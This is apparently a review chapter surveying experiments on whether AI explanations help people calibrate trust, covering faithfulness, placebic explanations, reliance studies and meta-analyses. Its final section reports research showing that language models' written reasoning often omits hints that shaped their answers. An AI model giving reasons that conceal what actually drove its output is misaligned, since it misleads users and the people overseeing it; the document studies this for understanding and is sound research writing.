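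People's behaviour did not match their questionnaire answers. Those who saw no explanation beside the 97% classifier reported the most trust in it, but they were the least likely to follow it when it was wrong. They did so 6% of the time, compared with 36% for those who saw faithful words. This result is worrying, but it rests on very few observations. Each person had only about one chance to be misled, and each condition had roughly 32 people, so the gap amounts to ten people at most. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the behavioural results as ambiguous.

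### Empty and invented explanations

Random highlights usually look odd to anyone who reads the tweet, but a sentence that explains nothing may not. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted Langer's photocopier experiment to a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch.

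Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real ones, which described how the app used a person's age, weight and height to work out calories and nutritional values, and how certain each recommendation was.

| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
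| Agreed that the explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eight of the ten people who had learned nothing about the algorithm thus felt that they understood it better. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and Eiband and colleagues report the numbers without testing them statistically. The difference in salad choices is particularly uncertain, because a split at least as uneven as 0 against 4 would occur about 9% of the time even if the explanations had no effect.

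The placebic explanations were not entirely empty either. One told users that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This gives an empty reason but still promises a better result, and several participants mentioned that promise when they explained their choice. A fairer comparison would have given the promise to all three groups and varied only the reason. The experiment is stronger evidence that people rate empty reasons as highly as real ones than it is that empty reasons change what people do.

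Papenmeier and colleagues had left open whether people would accept explanations that look sensible but misrepresent the model. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining the Unexplainable* with SAL3, a program whose advice was random and so had no reasons behind it. They asked 162 people to predict whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day and whether water was safe to drink. SAL3 offered a prediction for each case, and the researchers selected cases so that half of the predictions were right.

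SAL3's predictions were guesses, and the researchers used a second program to generate unfaithful explanations for them. The program searched real records for similar cases that supported whatever SAL3 had predicted. For one prediction of low stroke risk, the explanation was that 86% of people with similar values were also at low risk. This was true of the selected records but had played no part in the prediction. When fewer than 60% of the similar cases supported the prediction, the program instead listed features that would have changed the prediction if their values had been different.

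In the 473 cases where participants at first disagreed with SAL3, the explanations roughly doubled the odds that they would switch to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). The estimated chance of switching rose from 71% to 87% among the least confident participants and from 10% to 14% among the most confident. People who saw explanations also reported more trust in SAL3 and more confidence in their final answers. SAL3's predictions were no better than coin tosses, so the added trust and confidence were unjustified. The interval for switching barely excludes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect, but the result for trust is firmer (odds ratio 2.68, interval 1.36 to 5.31).

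In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues got the opposite result with "bogus" explanations, which are plausible but have little to do with the model. Their participants judged whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants leaned towards their own intuitions. People probably have firmer opinions about pop songs than about the chemistry of drinking water, which may have made them harder to persuade, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

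### Explanations that teach the wrong lesson

Some explanations are wrong about the thing they describe, regardless of what the model did. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment in which 136 people identified bird species with the help of an AI whose explanations could be wrong even when its answer was right. In an example from *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, the system correctly names a Cerulean Warbler but describes a small bird with a white belly and a grey head. According to a summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially those who knew little about birds. Novices are less able than experts to recognize a wrong description and ignore it, because they have less knowledge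 to check it against.

Novices may also remember an incorrect explanation. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style with the help of an AI that explained its answers in words. When incorrect explanations accompanied correct advice, people did worse both while working with the AI and afterwards, when they classified buildings alone. The researchers call this a misinformation effect.

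For example, an AI might correctly label a church as Gothic but give its round arches as the reason. A user who accepts the label would answer correctly but learn a false rule, because round arches are typical of the earlier Romanesque style. Without the AI, the user would then label the next Romanesque church "Gothic". Measuring accuracy and reliance during the collaboration would not reveal this harm, since the user followed correct advice and got the right answer. An experiment has to test users without the AI to detect it, and most do not.

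Cabitza and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in logic puzzles, where misleading explanations of accurate advice also influenced people's decisions. They call it the "XAI halo effect".

Baer and colleagues object that experiments like these measure how well people and AI perform together, so an incorrect explanation might lower performance by changing how much people rely on the AI, without changing what they understand. This is a fair criticism of the results during collaboration, but it is less convincing for the later decline in the architecture experiment, because by then people had no advice to rely on.

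### How faithful an explanation needs to be

None of these experiments varied faithfulness by degrees. Real explanation methods usually capture only part of a model's reasoning, and developers compete to raise faithfulness scores by small amounts. Baer and colleagues tested whether 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree noticed differences in faithfulness.

Participants looked at a curve and predicted whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. One stretch of each curve contained an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B), while the rest wandered at random and had peaks and valleys of its own. A coloured highlight marked the part that had supposedly determined the AI's decision. People could hardly tell which peak or valley mattered without the highlight, and even with it they still had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

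The researchers varied faithfulness by shifting the highlight sideways, so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the stretch that mattered in the four groups respectively. Each participant practised predicting the AI's output on 20 curves, with feedback about its actual classification, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. This task is called forward simulation, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

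| Share of the highlight in the right place | Mean accuracy of predictions | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted the AI less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 percentage points, but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Differences of this size are plausible between competing explanation methods, so the experiment does not settle the comparison developers would most like answered.

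From 70% to 55% there was no detectable fall, which Baer and colleagues take as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because at 70% people were already within five points of guessing and their scores had little room to fall. Their test ruled out a further fall of ten points or more, but a fall that large would have put people well below chance. An easier task, in which people still did fairly well at 70%, might show understanding declining steadily.

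The spread of scores is more informative than the averages. With perfectly faithful highlights, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the classifications, while many others scored close to chance. With 70% or 55% of the highlight in the right place, nobody predicted more than 75% correctly. Less faithful explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out what the AI was doing. Even the successful predictors did not always know how they had done it, since only 12 of the 23 could name the peaks and valleys.

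People also judged their own understanding poorly. The 55% group performed barely better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group. Ratings of the explanations tracked actual performance only when the highlights were fully faithful. Designers who ask users whether an explanation helped may therefore get the least reliable answers when the explanations are worst.

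Every participant saw a highlight, so the experiment cannot show whether a badly placed one is worse than none. It also used an invented AI that was always right, and participants did not have to decide whether to follow its advice.

### Why people notice some bad explanations and miss others

Boxes over trees lowered people's opinion of a classifier, while an empty sentence about an algorithm seems to have raised people's trust in an app. This is probably because people react when an explanation clashes with what they expected. Someone who sees a picture of a dog already knows which parts look like a dog, so they can tell at a glance that a box over a tree is wrong. The sentence about the algorithm makes no claim about the mother, the meal or the calculation that a reader could find to be false.

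Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, measured such clashes directly. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, from 0% to 100% suitable. Participants read each CV and saw an algorithm's rating, which was accurate for three applicants and 40 percentage points too low for the other three. After each applicant, participants reported how closely the algorithm's rating matched what they expected and how much they trusted the algorithm.

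Inaccurate ratings surprised people more and lowered their trust. Statistically, surprise accounted for all of inaccuracy's effect on trust and about 43% of its effect on how far people departed from the algorithm's rating. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured surprise without controlling it, but it fits the idea that violated expectations alert people to a problem.

Half of the participants also saw a bar chart that showed how five features of the CV had counted for or against the applicant. When the algorithm's rating was too low, the bars were too low as well. One applicant had an above-average final grade and fluent English, but the chart showed both as negatives. Hunsicker and colleagues designed these charts to reveal the error, and expected people who compared them with the CV to become suspicious.

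The charts instead led people to follow inaccurate ratings more closely, and made little difference to how closely they followed accurate ones. The charts did not make inaccurate ratings more surprising. They increased people's sense of understanding the algorithm from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale.

This is one of the clearest results against the error-detection account. Flawed charts appeared only beside flawed ratings, so anyone who read the charts closely had strong evidence of an error. If explanations ever help people notice mistakes, they should have done so here. But the effect was small, and the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis after their main hypothesis about explanations had failed. Only about 40% of the participants had experience as recruiters, though accounting for this did not change the result.

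These charts may differ from the boxes over trees in how much work it takes to see the flaw. A misplaced box is visible on the picture itself. To catch a misleading bar, a participant had to look up the grade in the CV, know that it was good, and notice that the chart counted it against the applicant. The cost-benefit account predicts that many people will not make that effort. Those people may have seen the bars as five reasons for a low rating. The researchers also point to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen, which could explain why people did not move further from the low ratings even when the ratings surprised them.

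Some people may not notice that an explanation is empty or false because they do not read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a decision-support study whose researchers had assumed that participants would look at every explanation in detail, but found from the data that participants did not always do so.

Sadeghi and colleagues argue that explanations have little influence where people can easily judge the answer, and more where they cannot. That fits their own results with strokes and drinking water, and the finding that no explanation raised trust in the tweet classifier with 3% accuracy. It does not fit the experiment with cats and dogs, where people could judge every label but the boxes still changed their view of the system. People who can judge an answer may be harder to talk into a wrong one, but a strange explanation may still lower their opinion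 of the system.

### Faithfulness and meaningfulness together

The table sorts the results by whether the explanation was faithful to the model and whether it was meaningful to people. Asterisks mark experiments with an imitation system. These experiments had no model for the explanations to be faithful to, but the researchers presented them as the system's real reasons.

| | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
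|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Nourani and colleagues, cooking videos: fewer errors than with no explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues, faithful words: reported trust no higher than with no explanation. Nourani and colleagues, cats and dogs\*: perceived accuracy about the same as with no explanation. | Nourani and colleagues, cats and dogs\*: lower perceived accuracy. Hunsicker and colleagues, job applicants\*: people stayed closer to wrong ratings. |
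| **Unfaithful** | Sadeghi and colleagues, random predictions: more trust and more switching to the system's answer. Spillner and colleagues, Eurovision songs: fewer people followed the system. | Nourani and colleagues, cooking videos: more errors than with no explanation, through under-reliance. Papenmeier and colleagues, random words: lower reported trust in the 76% classifier. |

Three groups of results do not fit into the table. The placebic explanations in the nutrition app gave no reason that could be faithful or unfaithful. Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves so that people would not know beforehand which reasons made sense. The experiments with birds, buildings and puzzles varied whether the explanation was true of the case, not whether it was faithful to the model.

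The best evidence comes from explanations that are good in both respects or bad in both, so it cannot show which respect matters. The mismatched explanations for the cooking videos misrepresented the system and also made little sense as answers to the question. The same is true of random words in a tweet, so either fault could have caused the harm in both cases.

The other two cells could separate the two faults, but few experiments have tested them. The two experiments on meaningful but unfaithful explanations had conflicting results, and neither compared its invented explanations with faithful ones. Both results for explanations that are faithful but not meaningful come from imitation systems. Sadeghi and colleagues mention one case with a real classifier, which recognised wolves by the snow behind them. People rightly trusted it less once an explanation revealed this. Designers need to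 know much more about this cell, because an explanation method that works properly will produce such explanations for any model that has learned a shortcut.

A convincing test would use a real model that sometimes decides for odd reasons. It would show some people the model's true reasons and other people invented reasons that look better, then count separately how often each group follows right and wrong advice. None of the experiments in the table did all of this.

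## Experiments that compare advice with and without an explanation

Most designers have to decide whether to show whatever explanation their system can produce or the advice alone, rather than choose between a faithful explanation and a scrambled one. Researchers study that decision by giving two groups the same advice and explaining it to only one. The comparison measures what a designer gains or loses by adding an explanation, but it reveals little about how people read one.

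### The results that changed expectations

In 2020 many researchers still expected a gain. Three papers from that year and the next gave them reasons for doubt.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports experiments in which people judged from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw a program's prediction, and some also saw its confidence score or how much each feature had counted. The confidence score helped people calibrate their trust, because they followed the program more often when its confidence was high. The feature weights did not help with calibration. Even the confidence score did not make final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that calibration improves decisions only when people have knowledge the program lacks. Someone who rightly doubts a prediction about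 a hard census record may not have a better answer.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) used an AI about as accurate as the participants, to give people a better chance to contribute. Earlier experiments had often used programs much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow the advice more often also made them more accurate. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered questions from the American law school admission test with the AI's help. The comparison group saw the AI's advice with a confidence score. Other groups also saw reasons for the AI's preferred answer, or for its top two answers, and human experts had written some of these reasons.

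People who received AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested a fully transparent model. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some saw only the formula's estimate, and others saw the formula itself, including how much it added for each bathroom. People who could see a short formula were better at predicting what it would estimate, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. Mishra and colleagues interpret this as a problem of attention, in which people studied the model's reasoning when they should have been looking at the apartment.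 Understanding a system and catching its errors are evidently separate skills, and an explanation can improve one while worsening the other.

Two replies followed. Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think harder, and Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to make the thinking easier.

### Making people decide first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people accept explained advice because they don't examine the explanation closely. They tested three designs that interrupt quick acceptance, which they call cognitive forcing. One made people wait for the advice, one showed it only on request, and one required people to commit to their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction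 would therefore tend to reject those designs.

Many experiments on reliance ask participants for their own answer before showing them the advice, and this may change how they behave. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) therefore compared asking for an answer first with not asking, both with and without explanations.

In one experiment, researchers asked 300 people to imagine working in a student support office, and 298 finished. Each person read the records of 15 second-year students and decided who was likely to drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. About half of the participants decided before they saw the prediction and could then change their answer, while the rest saw the prediction straight away. Within each of these groups, about half also saw the three features that best supported the prediction,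 highlighted in red or green.

Deciding first increased over-reliance, with about 58% higher odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction (β = 0.46, p = .001). Explanations had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with wrong predictions or with predictions in general. Spillner and colleagues expected careless participants, if anything, to stick to their first answers, which would have made deciding first appear to reduce over-reliance. They conclude that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's suggestion, even when it was wrong.

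The data do not fully support that explanation. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result depends heavily on four particular students. The count of over-reliance also includes people who had made the same mistake before they saw the prediction, so it does not show how many switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Other comparisons have favoured deciding first. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, and another in which people who decided first performed better than people who received advice and an explanation together. Designers cannot rely on the procedure to protect users, but one experiment is not enough to conclude that it is harmful.

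The same participants also filled in a trust questionnaire. Their answers correlated only weakly with how often they agreed with the AI (r = .25), which means that reported trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in behaviour. The effect of explanations on reported trust depended on the procedure:

| Mean trust on a five-point scale | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the prediction straight away | 3.25 | 3.09 |
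| Decided first | 3.20 | 3.34 |

The differences were small, but the interaction was statistically reliable. A laboratory that used only one of the two procedures could have reported that explanations raise trust or that they lower it, depending on which procedure it chose. Some of the contradictions in the literature may be due only to such differences in procedure.

### Making the answer easier to check

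Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) changed the task rather than the procedure. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested an exit from a maze, sometimes with an explanation that showed the route. The explanation made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes but reduced it on hard ones, where it saved people much more effort.

This is the best experimental evidence that explanations can help people reject wrong advice, but it is limited because few explanations are as easy to check as a drawn route. Feature weights for a census record, for example, are harder to check.

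Judging the price of a used car is more like the census task than the maze task. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, cited earlier, accuracy rose with compliance, and the details show how hard it is to separate the two. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, including one that explanations would lead to more correct decisions. Each of the 240 participants judged 16 car listings from photographs, specifications and an asking price. Three automotive experts had already decided which prices were reasonable. A language model gave all participants advice and gave half of them a short reason for it.

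Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. The result narrowly met the criterion the researchers had set in advance, a one-sided test (p = .025), but the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00, which would mean no effect, to 1.33. Explanations made people follow right advice more often, but their effect on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = .404). The paper's figures are compatible with an odds ratio for following advice that was anywhere from about 17% smaller to 59% larger when the advice was right than when it was wrong. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, but it offers no positive evidence of one.

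Mishra and colleagues also tested a different kind of openness. The language model had made three separate judgments of each car, based on the photographs, the specifications, and both together. Half of the participants saw only the combined judgment, and half saw all three. The researchers expected people to become more careful when the judgments based on the photographs and the specifications disagreed.

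| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts agree, but people cannot see them | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Separate verdicts agree, and people see them | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Separate verdicts disagree, but people cannot see them | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Separate verdicts disagree, and people see them | 69.4% | 53.3% |

People followed the advice more when they saw the separate verdicts agree, and the increase was at least as large when the advice was wrong. Seeing the verdicts disagree had no effect. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence of correctness. Participants had no way of knowing this, and in ordinary life two sources that agree are often more reliable than one. But both verdicts came from the same model, which may make the same mistake twice. If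 a designer displays them as two opinions, users may treat them as independent evidence.

The changes add up when people receive both the separate verdicts and the reasons. Participants who saw both followed 77.4% of right advice and 64.6% of wrong advice, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for those who saw neither. The two rates rose by similar amounts, 9.6 and 8.4 percentage points. Mishra and colleagues suggest that none of the added information helped because it described how the system reached its advice and gave no new evidence about the car.

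In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues also asked people to judge cars. Their 200 participants decided whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw a program's advice and could change their answer. About half of them also saw SHAP feature weights. The researchers altered the program's inputs so that it was right only half the time, which removed the advantage of following a good adviser.

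People who found the program more transparent switched more often to both right and wrong answers. The researchers attribute the wrong switches to these people's greater tendency to believe the program was competent and to hold it responsible for the outcome. Once the researchers adjusted for these attitudes, greater perceived transparency went with fewer switches to wrong answers. They conclude that transparency helps people judge advice but also makes them defer to it.

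The experiment varied whether people saw feature weights, not whether they found the program transparent, so people who already trusted the program may have called it transparent for that reason. Seeing the weights made hardly any difference to their behaviour. It correlated at .04 with switches to right answers and at .11 with switches to wrong ones, and with 200 people neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Over twelve decisions, the average participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to a right one only 0.6 times. Consulting the program therefore made their answers slightly less accurate, with or without an explanation.

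### Telling people what a system gets wrong

If an explanation of the advice does not reveal errors, designers could tell users where errors are likely. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people chosen to resemble the British population. Each person looked at 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph appeared beside a program's estimate of the chance of melanoma, a score for how familiar that sort of image was to the program, and a map of the regions that had influenced the estimate.

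Everyone saw these explanations, so the experiment compares different ways of introducing the system. One group saw no examples beforehand, and the others saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or both. The last group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction, although the lesion is the same. For each case, participants then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy.

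The examples did not affect trust, whether they showed the program at its best or its worst. People who received the warning differed from people who saw no examples in how well their case-by-case ratings matched the program's performance, but only on some of the six performance measures. On a standard trust questionnaire, the differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' general readiness to trust AI and other background factors. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told participants which lesions were cancerous.

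Ventura and colleagues think that people noticed how good the program was. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the program did better on some sets than on others. The researchers scored calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the program's performance on the cases that person saw. For case-by-case trust, the set of cases explained on average about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introductions only about 3%.

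But the distance between ratings and accuracy would vary between sets even if people had noticed nothing. Suppose everyone rated the program at 70%. They would seem perfectly calibrated if their program was right 70% of the time and badly calibrated if it was right half the time, so the set of cases would explain all of the variation in distance. The ratings themselves are better evidence of whether people noticed a difference, and the set of cases explained only about 6% of their variation. The participants' three ratings also correlated strongly with one another (.87 to .93), so people may not have distinguished trusting a prediction from thinking it accurate.

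The experiment did not include a decision task, so it cannot show whether a warning changes reliance. People who receive a general warning learn that some predictions are fragile but not which ones, so they can only lower their trust in every prediction.

### Fitting the explanation to the user's trust

These designs all treat every user alike. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) argue that people who trust a system too little need reasons to follow it, while people who trust it too much need reasons to hesitate. They asked laypeople to answer school science questions and doctors to diagnose synthetic patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

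Trust at the start of a problem predicted whether people then accepted the AI's answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the experiments, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between .80 and .95.

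These correlations don't necessarily contradict the .25 that Spillner and colleagues found, because the two teams calculated different things. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions that people made at each level of trust and correlated the averages, which removes most of the differences between individuals. Trust can therefore predict average behaviour very well even when it predicts any one person's behaviour poorly. Srinivasan and Thomason also asked about trust just before each decision, whereas Spillner and colleagues asked once at the end.

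The researchers then varied the explanations. When trust fell below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. They tested the two measures separately and then together, and both worked. In the last of these experiments, a real language model advised 30 people with these adaptive explanations and another 30 without explanations. When trust was low, the adaptive explanations reduced the share of correct advice that people rejected from 65.1% to 44.4%. When trust was high, they reduced the share of wrong advice that people accepted from 56.4% to 42.4%.

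Improvements of this kind are what most of the other experiments failed to find. Srinivasan and Thomason add the share of right advice rejected to the share of wrong advice accepted and call the sum total inappropriate reliance. If r is the share of right advice that people accept and w the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

total inappropriate reliance = (1 − r) + w = 1 − (r − w).

The sum can fall only if the gap between r and w widens, so a fall means better discrimination, not just a change in how often people comply. With the language model, the sum fell from 83.5% to 68.2% at moments of low or high trust, so the gap roughly doubled, from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points.

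The same explanations worked less well when they were given at every opportunity. Supporting explanations then made the doctors' decisions less accurate, and counter-arguments lost much of their effect. People may stop reading explanations that always appear.

Three features of the experiments weaken these results. The groups had only 20 or 30 people. The largest effects come from decisions people made while their trust was low or high. The explanations could have changed who was in that state and on which questions, so the groups may not have been comparable at those moments. Supporting explanations also came with a compulsory 15-second wait. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance among people with high trust, so some of the benefit attributed to explanations may come from slowing down.

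The method would also be hard to use outside a laboratory. People rarely rate their trust after every decision, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate it well from behaviour. Their best estimates correlated at about .5 with reported trust, and their methods were poor at detecting the moments of low and high trust when the AI should intervene. Participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, which the researchers acknowledge is impossible in most real settings.

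### Pooled results

A single experiment of this size can easily mislead, so researchers combine the results of several in a meta-analysis. They convert each result to a common scale, usually the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and then average the converted results. On this scale, 0 means no difference.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined results from nine articles. People who received advice with explanations were clearly more accurate than people who worked alone, by 0.59, but most of that difference came from the advice. Compared with advice alone, explanations added 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The true effect in a further study would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74. The evidence in 2022 was therefore compatible with explanations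 substantially reducing accuracy in some settings and substantially improving it in others.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered three times as many articles, which made its estimate of the average effect more precise. Advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, and by 0.09 compared with advice alone (interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the used-car experiment, where the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be about one extra correct decision in a hundred.

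Even that figure may be too high. Haag graded the studies by their risk of bias, looking for faults such as unclear randomisation, the exclusion of participants after the fact, and selective reporting. The average gain was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, which is not distinguishable from zero, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, so the last figure is uncertain. Without them the overall gain falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero. The kind of explanation made no reliable difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature weights and similar displays, 0.07 for examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what change in the case would have reversed the advice.

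*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments from 74 papers to test whether people working with an AI outperformed the better of the two working alone. On average, they did worse. They tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short when the AI was better. Including an explanation with the AI's advice made no detectable difference to how well they did.

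Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reply in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether an answer had been correct. In their reanalysis, people working with an AI that gave explanations did clearly worse than the better of the two alone when they got no such feedback, and probably did better when they got it. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

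| | What the researchers compared | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Accuracy with explained advice and with advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | Accuracy with explained advice and with advice alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Berger and colleagues, explanations without feedback | Performance of people with AI and of the better of the two alone | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
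| Berger and colleagues, explanations with feedback | Performance of people with AI and of the better of the two alone | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The argument makes sense in theory, because feedback lets people learn how often convincing explanations accompany wrong answers. It also fits the experiments of 2026. Explanations or warnings did little for participants' judgement in the studies of used cars, student dropouts and skin lesions, which gave no feedback. Srinivasan and Thomason did give their participants feedback, and those participants judged better.

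The evidence is still thin. Only 24 of the 370 results in the reanalysis combined explanations with feedback, and no study in the collection assigned feedback at random. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that people can learn. Berger and colleagues checked the other differences that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and none reversed the pattern, but they agree that only an experiment that varies feedback directly can show whether feedback causes the pattern. Feedback would also be of little use to people who learn the outcome of a decision years later or never.

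### What pooling can and cannot show

The two meta-analyses of accuracy make a large average benefit unlikely, at least for the kinds of explanation and task that researchers have tested most. The upper end of Haag's interval, 0.16, would mean fewer than two extra correct decisions in a hundred in the used-car experiment. But both teams had to discard most of the studies they found so that the ones they compared were similar. Haag left out experiments in which people estimated a quantity, predicted the model's output, or received explanations only after a task, to learn from them. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations might help most in this last kind of experiment.

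The remaining studies may still differ in what counts as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, including the one tested by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, while Haag treated some advice with a confidence score as unexplained. So the same display can count in favor of explanations in one analysis and against them in the other. In the 2020 study, the confidence score helped people calibrate their trust, but the feature weights did not.

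A more serious difficulty is that accuracy does not measure calibration. Following advice more often can raise or lower accuracy depending on how good the system is, so a pooled average depends partly on how good the researchers made their systems. Haag could not test for this effect, because too few studies reported the necessary figures or the systems were too alike. An average near zero could mean that explanations never change anyone's judgement, or that they help in half the studies and harm in the rest.

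Romeo and Conti (2026), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed research on the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce this bias, and that explanations can strengthen misplaced trust when they are too technical or too simple. They recommend designs that prompt people to verify the advice. A review that describes results in words can cover more outcomes than a meta-analysis, bringing together questionnaires, switching rates and accuracy, but it cannot estimate the size of the combined effect.

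Averaging the different measures would not solve the problem, because the same experiment can find a rise in reported trust, agreement and accuracy, and only the rise in accuracy is necessarily an improvement. A useful meta-analysis of calibration would need to include how often people in every study followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, each with and without the explanation. Many papers report neither rate. Berger and colleagues ask researchers to publish a record of every decision by every participant, so that others can calculate both rates later.

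## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Language models usually explain their answers even when no one asks, whereas feature weights and highlighted regions appear only if a designer adds them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, attribute this to training: developers tune the models on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer longer responses. The designer then decides whether to shorten the explanation, remove it or put something beside it.

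Explanations written by a language model also differ from a chart of feature weights. They read fluently whether the answer is right or wrong. They normally give only reasons for the answer, while a chart can also show features that counted against it. They may not describe how the model reached the answer. Kim and colleagues treat them as accounts of why an answer is correct, not of why the model produced it.

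### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Many recent models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether it is one, researchers often ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

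A language model's written reasoning often omits information that influenced its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning, disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. According to the review, these models are still more faithful than other language models.

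*Lie to Me* (2026) compares traces with the answers that follow them. In three models, between 93% and 98% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 0% to 5% of the answers did. These traces mentioned hints much more often than those in the 2025 study. The paper found large differences between families of models and between kinds of hint, so a figure for one model may not hold for another. Users may never see the trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary instead, according to Palod and colleagues. A user may therefore read an account that omits the decisive influence, even though the model wrote it in the trace.

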